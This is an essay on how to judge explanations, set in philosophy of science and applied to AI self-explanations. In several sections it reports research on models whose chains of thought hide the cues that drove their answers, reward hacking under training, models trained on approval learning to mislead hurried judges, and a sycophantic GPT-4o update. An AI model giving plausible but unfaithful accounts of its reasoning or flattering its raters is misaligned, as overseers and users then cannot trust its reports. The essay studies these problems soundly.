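# Judging Explanations by Their Predictions Rather Than Their Persuasiveness

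## What is being judged, and what a good standard must do

An explanation is an answer to why something happened or is so. People judge explanations by whether they are convincing, how much they account for with how few assumptions, or whether they help people predict better. Philosophers of science have argued over these standards for most of a century. The argument now matters in practice because language models (programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that produce text) explain their own answers on request, and developers can train them to give whatever kind of explanation earns a high score. The developers therefore have to decide what the score should measure.

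### Explanations and self-explanations

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*, divided an explanation into the explanandum, the sentence that describes the puzzling fact, and the explanans, the sentences offered to account for it. In one of their examples, the explanandum is that the mercury in a thermometer plunged into hot water drops a little, then rises fast. The explanans contains particular circumstances (a glass tube, partly full of mercury, in hot water) and general laws about how heat spreads and materials expand. The glass warms and expands first, making room for the mercury to sink, and then the mercury warms and expands far more than the glass did. A statement can be true and detailed without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which may describe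 a species with complete accuracy but leave its development and behaviour unexplained.

An AI self-explanation is a model's own account of why it gave an output or how it behaves on a class of inputs. The model's behaviour is the explanandum, and the factors the account names are the explanans. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, distinguish explanations given after the answer from those given before it, which researchers call chains of thought. Neither order guarantees that the explanation matches the process behind the answer. Hempel and Oppenheim had a similar worry about explanations of human action. Anyone can make up a motive after the fact, and such an account may have no predictive force. They accepted motives as explanations only where one could test for the motive and had general laws connecting it with conduct.

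### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties that earlier research had often treated as one. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its hearer. Faithfulness is how accurately it reports what drove the model's behaviour. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose engineers train a second program on human-written explanations and use it to supply a reason for each decision the first program makes. The reasons will sound like ones a person would give, but nothing ties them to how the first program works.

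In their example of the harm, a judge receives a computer's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here, worse than one so clumsy that the judge ignores it. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they called the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

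Jacovi and Goldberg also concluded that researchers should keep human opinions about the quality of an explanation out of any test of its faithfulness. Someone who could tell by reading whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Readers can only report the explanation's plausibility, meaning whether it matches their own idea of how the model ought to decide.

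Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so almost any explanation will be wrong about the model's behavior on some input. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a looser requirement. The explanation need not recount every internal computation, but it must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combine.

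### The planted-cue experiments

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed how unfaithful a plausible explanation can be. They planted a cue in the prompt, a piece of text or a pattern that should have no bearing on the answer. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, say B. The models then often chose B when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues recount that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The chains of thought contained detailed arguments for the wrong option on other grounds and never mentioned the position of the answers.

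Jacovi and Goldberg had pointed out that nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to compare its explanation with. The design gets around this difficulty. If the experimenter adds a cue, changes nothing else, and the answer changes, then the cue is known to be one cause of the change, without looking inside the model. An explanation that doesn't mention the cue has left out something that affected the answer.

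Later models did better, but still not well. When Chen and colleagues (2025, also summarized by Barez and colleagues) used an explicit suggested answer as the cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer models with signs of a user's preferences, such as political leanings. Among the answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to follow it. In every model, this happened less often when the sign came through a tool, such as in a retrieved email, than when it was in the user's own message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

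Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an omitted cue may show only that the explanation is incomplete, because a short text cannot include everything that influenced an answer. If compression causes the omission, drawing more explanations from the same model should eventually produce one that mentions the cue. With a cue of the form "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts was close to 90% for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for two others. Extra attempts hardly helped when the cues were hidden in metadata or visual marks. Compression therefore explains some of the omissions, but probably not most of them. Even when it does, a reader who has to rely on a single explanation still doesn't learn that the cue influenced the answer.

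### A loan-screening model

An invented case makes the difference easier to handle. A bank uses a model to screen loan applications. The model refuses every applicant with an income under £20,000, and every applicant who lives in one of certain postcodes, whatever the income. It accepts everyone else. Asked how it decides, it might give any of these explanations:

- Explanation A: it weighs the applicant's whole financial picture.
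- Explanation B: it refuses applicants with an income under £20,000.
- Explanation C: it refuses applicants with an income under £20,000, and also applicants from certain postcodes, which it lists.

Readers like A best and C least, because A describes what a careful lender would do, while the postcode rule in C looks arbitrary and perhaps discriminatory. But A is false, because the model ignores savings, debts and everything else in a financial picture. B is true but incomplete, and it fits every refusal of a low earner.

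Suppose the model refuses an applicant who earns £31,000 and lives in a listed postcode. Someone who had read only B would have expected the model to accept her, while someone who had read A would have had to guess from her savings and debts. Only C leads to the right prediction. The postcode is like Turpin's cue, because it changes the decision but the explanations people prefer don't mention it. B also fails to meet Barez and colleagues' requirement for faithfulness, since it omits a factor that decides some cases by itself.

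### Three standards and two practices

Fit with intuition rates an explanation by whether it seems right to the hearer and gives a feeling of understanding. Unification rates an explanation by how many separate facts it derives from few assumptions or patterns, as Newton derived the motions of the planets and of falling bodies from the same laws. The prediction standard rates an explanation by whether people predict better with it than without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, apply this standard to self-explanations by measuring how far an explanation closes the gap between an observer's accuracy and perfect accuracy.

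The standards can favor different explanations. For the loan model, fit with intuition favors A and prediction favors C. Which one unification favors is less obvious, because B uses one rule where C uses two, but C covers refusals that B does not.

People in forecasting and auditing apply standards like these for a living. The organizers of a forecasting contest score the probabilities people gave in advance against what happened. An auditor checks an account someone else wrote, typically a company's statement of its own finances, against evidence the auditor chooses. Both fields have long dealt with people who are persuasive but turn out to be wrong, and with people who work out what the checker looks at and focus on that.

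### How a score changes a model

A language model's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a prompt, and each answer receives a score. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats many times, using the updated model each time. The score, also called the training signal or reward, can come from people or, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, from a second model that has learned to imitate people's preferences. The algorithm has no access to what the developers hoped the score would measure.

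Suppose the bank rewards its model with readers' ratings, and readers give explanation A 8 points out of 10, B 6 and C 3. At the start the model produces each explanation a third of the time, but over several rounds A becomes more common until it appears nearly always. The ratings have gone up and the explanations have become less faithful, while the model still refuses the same applicants for the same reasons.

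The general point goes by the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who in 1975 wrote about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, found at least four mechanisms behind it:

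- Regressional: if the measure is the goal plus some random error, then choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest errors. No inexact measure escapes this.
- Extremal: the pursuit of very high scores leads into unusual territory, where the old relationship between measure and goal may not hold.
- Causal: someone acts on the measure in a way that bypasses the goal, like a teacher who raises marks by rewriting them.
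- Adversarial: another party with goals of its own exploits the measure.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example that shows why a measure can look sound until training begins. In the example, a model has three possible answers to a prompt, and the reward is 60% true quality and 40% a feature unrelated to quality.

| Answer | How often the model gives it at first | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
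|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and common | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre and common | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Poor and rare | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

A researcher who sampled the untrained model would see almost only the two common answers, which the reward ranks correctly. After training that maximizes the reward, the model gives the poor answer every time. The average reward rises from about 0.55 to 0.64, while average quality falls from about 0.74 to 0.40.

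Real training runs show the same separation. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features of its text. That reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 scored answers, while the true reward stayed near zero. Often the separation comes later. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high score tends to reflect real quality early in training, but reflects superficial features once the model's answers no longer resemble those the developers used to design the score.

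### Four demands on a training signal

Developers who want faithful self-explanations need a proxy standard for rewarding them, because they cannot observe faithfulness. To be usable, the standard must meet four requirements.

A good standard must be computable, meaning that some procedure can turn an explanation into a number without anyone knowing the model's real reasons beforehand. Ratings easily meet this requirement, and some tests of behaviour do too. For example, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert a phrase into a question and check whether the model's decision changes. They reward the model for mentioning the phrase in its explanation if the decision changed, and for omitting it if the decision stayed the same. They cannot prepare the correct labels once and reuse them, because the labels depend on the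 model's decisions, which can change during training.

The signal must also take little enough compute to use in training. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations on 7,000 pairs of questions. For each pair, five predictor models each made one prediction with the explanation and one without, so evaluating one model once took 70,000 predictions. Training needs fresh scores at every step, so a procedure that is practical for a study may require far too much compute to serve as a reward.

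The score must also track faithfulness, so that more faithful explanations generally earn more. Readers' ratings fail this requirement in the loan model example, because readers rated the only complete explanation lowest. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a less obvious failure. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text and presents them as the reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because they can recognize a wrong answer by its highlighted punctuation. Yet the highlights carry no information about why the system answered as it did. A score for how much an explanation helps people can therefore be high even when the explanation is not faithful at all. How well such a score tracks faithfulness depends heavily on what people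 are trying to predict.

Finally, the score must still track faithfulness when models are trained on it. An early test counted an explanation as unfaithful if an inserted word changed the model's answer and the explanation did not mention the word. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model can pass this test perfectly by repeating the entire input as its explanation. The loan model could do the same by copying the application form, postcode included, and the reader would learn nothing about which entries mattered. Few explanations look like that until they are rewarded, so applying a score to explanations that models already give can show whether it tracks faithfulness now, but not whether it still would after training. To find that out, researchers have to work out what the highest-scoring explanation would look like, or train a model on the score and measure its faithfulness with a test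 that was not part of the reward.

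## Fit with intuition and the feeling of understanding

Fit with intuition is the easiest of the three standards to apply, because it only requires asking people for their impression of an explanation. Psychologists usually ask for a rating on a numerical scale, while developers of language models more often show people two answers and ask which is better.

Persuasiveness is the change an explanation makes in what its hearer believes, which is different from how well the explanation fits the hearer's intuitions. A loan officer who already thinks the bank's model weighs each applicant's whole financial picture will find explanation A satisfying, but it won't change her mind. A physicist can persuade students of a claim about quantum mechanics by showing them measurements, even though the claim still seems absurd to them.

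The feeling of understanding also differs from understanding itself, which is an ability. Someone who understands the loan model can say which applicants it will refuse and what would have to change for it to accept them. The officer feels that she can do this, but explanation A leaves out the postcodes.

### Lovely and likely explanations

Inference to the best explanation is the practice of accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton (2000) pointed out that "best" can mean either the likeliest explanation, which is the one most probably true, or the loveliest, which is the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. The claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is likely but not lovely, since it is almost certainly correct but provides no understanding.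 A theory that traces a hundred unrelated misfortunes to a single conspiracy is lovely but very unlikely.

Lipton's claim was that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. "Accept the likeliest hypothesis" is useless advice, like telling a cook that great chefs make the tastiest meals. Scientists need signs of likeliness that they can recognize, and he suggested that they look for wide scope, precision, a mechanism, unification and simplicity. (The last two also have formal definitions that don't depend on anyone's reaction.)

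His main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who investigated childbed fever in a nineteenth-century maternity hospital. Nearly all the cases were in the first of its two wards. Poor diet, overcrowding and "epidemic influences" could each cause a fever, but none of them differed between the wards. The wards did differ in that medical students examined women in the first straight after performing autopsies. When Semmelweis had the students disinfect their hands, the women in that ward stopped catching the fever. The explanation was lovely because it accounted for the difference between the wards, which also gave Semmelweis a way to test it.

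Lipton did not think he had shown that lovely explanations tend to be true. "Why should we suppose that ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds?" he asked, and replied only that every other method of induction is equally hard to justify. His definition is also open to abuse, because loveliness is how much an explanation would help *if* it were correct, and a hearer can judge that without knowing whether it is correct. This does limited damage in science, where the evidence has usually eliminated most of the false candidates before anyone compares their loveliness, but a reader who cannot look inside a language model has eliminated almost none of them.

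### What intuition is good for

An experienced person's reaction to an explanation draws on knowledge she may be unable to put into words. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed that such reactions deserve trust only when the environment contains stable regularities and the person has had the chance to learn them through practice and feedback. Kahneman was known for studying errors of intuition, and Klein for studying fire commanders and other professionals whose quick judgments were often good.

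An underwriter who has watched thousands of loans succeed or fail may meet both conditions, and if an account of why a borrower defaulted sounds wrong to her, the bank should listen. But her experience is with borrowers, and hardly anyone has had comparable practice with AI self-explanations, because readers don't find out afterwards which ones were faithful. Her sense of what a sensible lender would do may even mislead her about a model whose lending decisions aren't sensible.

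Intuition is also often the only check available. A historian cannot rerun events without an assassination to see whether war would still have broken out, and someone reading a model's explanation of its own behavior usually cannot test the model on other inputs. The reader can still reject an explanation that contradicts itself or merely repeats the question. Intuition is therefore more useful for rejecting hopeless explanations than for choosing among the ones that sound good.

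The philosopher Henk de Regt gives the hearer a more fundamental role. According to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, he argues that science aims at correct explanations and that scientists can construct these only with theories that are intelligible to them, so science needs intelligible theories. Intelligibility is the value scientists place on the qualities that make a theory easier to use, so it depends on their skills as well as on the theory. A physicist who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see without calculating that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Equations that gave the same numbers but that no physicist could reason with would not be intelligible.

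*Scientific understanding* (de Regt, 2015) equates understanding a phenomenon with being able to use a theory to predict how the system will behave. If this is right, an explanation that nobody can follow has failed, however accurate it is. A million correct numbers describing a model's internal state, for example, would not explain its decision to anyone. The account gives less support to the *feeling* of understanding, because anyone can check whether a person understands by asking for predictions, whatever that person feels.

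### Trout's argument against the feeling

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argued that people accept explanations because they "feel right", and that this feeling doesn't indicate truth. The physician Galen was satisfied when he attributed melancholy to black bile, and Ptolemy was satisfied that the earth was at the centre of the universe. Copernicus wrote that the mind shudders at the alternatives to a sun-centred system. He was right about the sun, but his reaction was no better as evidence than Ptolemy's confidence.

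Trout traced much of the feeling of understanding to two biases, one of which is hindsight bias. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how probable various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their answers. People remembered giving events they believed had happened higher probabilities than they actually had. After three to six months, 84% showed the bias. People normally explain an outcome after they know it, so the same bias can make the outcome look inevitable and a thin explanation look sufficient.

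The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people which causes of death were most frequent in the United States, and what odds they would give that their answers were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, compared with the 99% that those odds imply. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time. Trout also worries that people stop looking for other explanations once they feel that they understand, so a false explanation can survive for a long time.

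These figures support a weaker conclusion than Trout's, which was that the feeling of understanding does not even correlate positively with accurate explanation. The people who were most certain about causes of death were right more often, though they were answering factual questions, not assessing explanations. A more cautious reading is that the feeling carries some information, but far less than it seems to, and that the person who has it cannot tell how much.

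de Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, replied that Trout had thrown out understanding along with the feeling, and *The epistemic value of understanding* (2009) extends the criticism to Hempel. Trout answered that he had attacked only counterfeit understanding. Their real disagreement is over truth. Trout holds that only accurate theories give genuine understanding, while de Regt allows that idealized or even fictional models can give it if scientists can use them well. Neither of them treats the feeling as evidence.

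### What people find satisfying

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured how much people overrate their own understanding. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the study, participants rated on a 7-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. The later ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. This makes the feeling of understanding less reliable for judging self-explanations, since they are meant to describe a mechanism.

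The drop in ratings may occur partly because trying to explain something makes people more modest, and not only because they discover particular gaps. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found in three preregistered studies that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things. Petri Ylikoski argues in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* that scientists also overestimate the detail and coherence of what they know. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends that scientists use formal models to expose gaps in their understanding, and preregister their studies by committing to their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the data, for the same purpose.

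Other experiments vary the explanation and hold the facts constant. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of 18 psychological findings, each with a good or a bad explanation. One finding, the "curse of knowledge," was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Half the explanations also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the reasoning.

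The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated the good explanations higher than the bad ones. Adding the irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings that novices and students gave to bad explanations, but it did not raise the experts' ratings of them. Experts rated good explanations lower when the neuroscience was added.

Scurich and Shniderman (2014) reported in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* that most attempts to reproduce this effect, and a similar one for brain images, had failed. Ten years later, however, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, cited a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants that found a mild but clear effect among laypeople.

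The results of their two studies differed in places. In the classroom study, 887 students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to +2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience jargon and 0.28 with it. In a preregistered online study with all 18 findings and 430 participants, the jargon raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise.

People can tell an explanation from a restatement on average, but a single rating is a very noisy sign of which one they read. For anyone who wants to use ratings as a measure, this result from the online study matters more than the neuroscience. On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, even though the bad ones explained nothing. Some experts gave bad explanations 2 or 3 points. Ratings also varied about as much from one finding to another as between good and bad explanations.

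In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo asked people to diagnose patients whose two symptoms could come from one disease or from two separate ones. As an invented example, suppose 1 person in 1,000 has the single disease and 1 in 20 has each of the other two. If the two diseases are independent, 1 person in 400 has both, so the two-disease diagnosis is two and a half times as probable. Lombrozo found that people needed disproportionately strong probabilistic evidence before they gave up the simpler diagnosis. Some who chose it when it was improbable later overestimated how common the single disease was. People did switch to the two-disease diagnosis when the probabilities clearly favored it, so they seem to rely on simplicity when they don't know the probabilities.

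People don't always prefer simpler explanations, though. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reviews experiments in which people preferred longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that gave the phenomenon an empty label. People may prefer fewer causes in a tidy diagnostic puzzle but more in an account of everyday events. Training a system to earn high ratings will favor whatever works on its raters, even without a theory of when each preference applies.

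### Approval as a training signal

A reward model, which imitates people's preferences during training, usually learns from their choices between pairs of answers. A standard formula gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Suppose raters choose the more fluent of two equally faithful self-explanations 73% of the time. The formula then puts the fluent one about 1 point ahead. Suppose also that raters can only just detect faithfulness, and choose the more faithful of two equally fluent explanations 55% of the time, which is worth 0.2 points. If the two effects are additive, a fluent but unfaithful explanation scores 0.8 points more than a faithful but clumsy one, and raters prefer it 69% of the time. They prefer it even though they value faithfulness, because fluency is much easier for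 them to see.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that stood in for human approval. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for the passages and 18% for the programs. Some answers about the passages cited invented or selectively chosen evidence, and some faulty programs passed the simple tests that judges tended to write. Nobody had told the models to mislead. The judges were in a hurry and the models are now very old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the process does not depend on the models being weak.

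Stronger models are, if anything, harder to judge by how convincing they are. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A persuasive case can still be true, but if a rater approves whatever convinces her, her approval gives the developer weaker evidence that an explanation is correct as models become more persuasive.

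Developers can also have a language model rate explanations, which is faster and cheaper, but the problem remains because the model's ratings also depend on how the text reads. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) note that AI judges have known biases towards longer answers, answers in certain positions and text from their own model family. In May 2026 they reported an experiment on whether explanations that such judges rate highly are useful.

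One study used a conventional forecasting program to predict a French household's weekly electricity consumption. A standard technique called SHAP divided each forecast into contributions from the inputs, such as the time of year and consumption in previous weeks. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned these numbers into plain prose. In an earlier study, AI judges had rated the two models' explanations an average of 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then stood in for non-expert readers and made 2,730 judgments across five tasks, some with the explanations and some without.

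In one task, readers estimated how far off a forecast was by choosing among four ranges of error. Some saw an explanation of that forecast, and others saw a placebo, an equally polished explanation of a different week's forecast.

| What the reader saw besides the data | Correct judgments | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The real explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
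| A placebo explanation | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were small enough that they could be due to chance. Confidence rose with the real explanation and almost as much with the placebo, though the placebo increase just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Lukassen and colleagues infer that adding text raises confidence whatever the text says. The inference is reasonable but shaky, because adding explanations did not clearly raise confidence in every task.

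A stronger result came from a task in which the researchers corrupted the program's inputs, for instance by giving it impossibly low consumption for the preceding winter weeks. Readers had to say whether each forecast was reliable. They caught 30% of the bad forecasts without an explanation and 15% with one. The explanations accurately reported which inputs had moved the forecast, and this made the bad forecasts seem sensible. So an explanation can accurately describe a program's computation and still make readers worse at deciding whether to rely on the result.

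These readers were fairly old language models, and the explanations described a separate program, so the results don't directly measure how people respond to self-explanations. The samples were also too small to rule out a modest benefit. When readers had to predict how the forecast would change after a change in the inputs, 57.9% were right with the explanation and 53.3% without it, a difference that could be real or due to chance. The study does show that an explanation can be rated above 4 out of 5 without giving readers a noticeable benefit.

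### How to win approval without explaining

Fluency is the easiest quality of an explanation to improve, and a reader can mistake it for depth. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes people who believe a source, such as an AI, has given them a deep explanation when the explanation is shallow. Most readers could rate the loan model's explanation A higher if it were rewritten as a well-organized paragraph about "a holistic assessment of affordability", even if the rewrite added no true statements.

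Detail works in a similar way. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people waiting at a photocopier. For a small job, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when told the person was in a rush, and 93% when told "because I have to make copies". With a larger job the empty reason made no difference, presumably because people then stopped to think about it. A language model can supply more impressive padding. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions in the prompt by as much as 27%, mainly by getting the models to make more factual claims. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the claims less accurate.

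In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them excessively. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Users had liked the new version in trials. A few expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The testers' intuition was a better guide than users' approval, as Kahneman and Klein would predict for people with long experience of examining models.

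A model's explanation can also match what the reader already believes. In two experiments, Scurich and Shniderman had people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Readers judged the study sound and the neuroscience persuasive when the result agreed with their prior beliefs, and criticized the identical study when it did not. A model that can infer its reader's opinions could tailor its explanations to them. If it rejected two loan applications by the same rule, it might tell a customer who trusts the bank that her savings were too low, and tell one who suspects discrimination that her postcode was decisive. Both would be satisfied, and neither could detect the problem from her own explanation. An investigator could detect it by asking about the same refusal while posing as each customer and comparing the answers.

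## Unification and simplicity

The bank's two customers received different explanations for refusals that came from one rule, when one explanation would have covered both. Unification judges an explanation by comparing the number of facts it explains with the number of assumptions it uses. In principle, anyone could count these and get the same result regardless of how the explanation felt, but philosophers have argued for fifty years about what to count.

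### Fewer laws to accept

In 1974 the philosopher Michael Friedman proposed that science explains by reducing the number of independent phenomena that people have to accept as brute facts. Kepler's laws describe how planets move and Galileo's law describes how bodies fall near the earth, but neither gives any reason to expect the other. Both follow, to a close approximation, from Newton's mechanics, so physicists who accept Newton's mechanics have fewer brute facts to accept. Friedman's other example was the theory that gases consist of moving molecules. Three separate gas laws follow from this theory and the same mechanics, so the laws that cover planets and falling bodies also cover gases.

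The trouble is that anyone can join Kepler's laws to Galileo's with the word "and", call the result a single law, and derive both from it. To rule this out, Friedman used the idea of independent acceptability. One claim is acceptable independently of another if there are sufficient grounds for accepting the first that are not sufficient grounds for accepting the second. A law counts as one law only if it cannot be split into parts that are acceptable independently of the whole. "Kepler and Galileo" splits easily, because observations of planets support the first half and have no bearing on the second. Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?*, restate the theory as four conditions. Law X explains law Y if and only if:

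- X entails Y;
- Y is acceptable independently of X;
- X does not split into independently acceptable parts;
- X has at least two consequences that are acceptable independently of X and of each other.

Philip Kitcher found a counterexample to Friedman's account in 1976. A law about the pressure, volume and temperature of gases, together with the first law of thermodynamics, explains how a gas expands when no heat enters or leaves it. But the two laws have separate evidence, so under the third condition the pair can't explain anything. Roche and Sober think this refutes Friedman's wording but not his idea. They propose that the explaining laws must entail the result and that every part of them must be needed to do so. The gas example meets this requirement because it needs both laws, whereas the conjunction of Kepler's and Galileo's laws fails it because Kepler's laws follow without Galileo's.

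Newton's law of gravitation is a worse problem for Friedman's test, which counts the best-known unifying law in physics as three laws. Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation*, divided it into laws for the attraction between two astronomical bodies, between an astronomical body and a small one, and between two small ones. The planets support the first, falling apples the second, and Cavendish's laboratory measurements the third.

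Roche and Sober raise another objection, which their repair doesn't resolve. A physicist might accept Newton's laws but have no separate evidence for Kepler's. Under Friedman's definition, Newton's laws would not explain Kepler's for her, though they would for a colleague who has studied the planets. Evidence should affect whether people believe an explanation, but it is odd for evidence to determine whether something is an explanation at all.

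### Fewer patterns of argument

In *Explanatory Unification*, Kitcher (1981) kept the idea of unification but counted patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern is a template with blanks and instructions for filling them in. The Newtonian template is roughly to add up the forces on a body, divide by its mass to get its acceleration, and derive its path. The same template works for Mars and for an apple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a set of patterns unifies more when it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns, and has more stringent patterns, which restrict more tightly what can go in the blanks. Without the stringency criterion, the ideal pattern would be "X, therefore X", which yields every truth. Kitcher left open how many extra conclusions justify an extra pattern.

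Kitcher applied his unification theory to an old puzzle. Given the sun's position, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow, but only the first calculation explains anything. Kitcher answered that scientists already have a pattern for deriving objects' sizes from their origins and later changes. Deriving sizes from shadows would add a second pattern without adding conclusions, and it could not replace the first because many objects cast no shadow.

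Barnes (1992) argued that the theory still cannot determine the direction of explanation. Newton's laws work equally well backwards in time, so an astronomer can derive the planets' positions today from their positions next year. These backward derivations use the same laws and kinds of premises as the forward ones, and there are just as many of them. Yet next year's positions don't explain today's. This is a serious weakness in a standard for self-explanations, which are supposed to identify the causes of a model's behaviour.

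### Explaining without unifying, and the reverse

In *Explanation and determination*, a thesis that includes a revised version of his 2007 article on the subject, Gijsbers (2011) argued that unification is neither sufficient nor necessary for explanation. Suppose the only surviving record of a destroyed town lists its residents, their clubs and whether each was bald, and every member of the Rotary club was bald. The generalization "All Rotary members were bald" unifies many facts, and it unifies more of them the larger the club is, but it doesn't explain why John, a member, was bald.

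Unification is not necessary for explanation. Planck's proposal that light comes in discrete packets explained the radiation given off by hot bodies, but it contradicted the wave theory and broke many connections that physicists had relied on. At first hardly anyone believed it, not even Planck. Gijsbers concludes that unification affects whether people should believe an explanation's premises, and that whether the premises explain anything is a separate matter. In Roche and Sober's example, a rose and a fire hydrant are both red, and the right explanation is that each has its own cause.

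Spurious unification can also get a good count. Someone can take all the conclusions that a respectable pattern yields and derive each from itself, with an instruction that only those conclusions may fill the blank. The new pattern is as stringent as the old one and yields as much. Kitcher tried to exclude any pattern that would yield every sentence if someone relaxed its filling instructions. But "this is bigger than the moon, therefore this is bigger than the moon" passes his test, because even with relaxed instructions it yields only sentences saying that something is bigger than the moon.

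Schurz (2014), in *Unification and Explanation*, defends a theory he developed with Karel Lambert that scores a person's beliefs. Every hypothesis she accepts without deriving it lowers the score, and every observation she derives raises it. Consider the pattern "whatever God wants happens; God wanted this; therefore it happened". To explain 100 events this way, she needs the general law and 100 new guesses about what God wanted, so the net score is negative. Newton's laws cover any number of motions with a fixed set of hypotheses. Gijsbers accepts that this scoring rules out spurious unification, but the Rotary club example still gets a positive score if the club is large enough.

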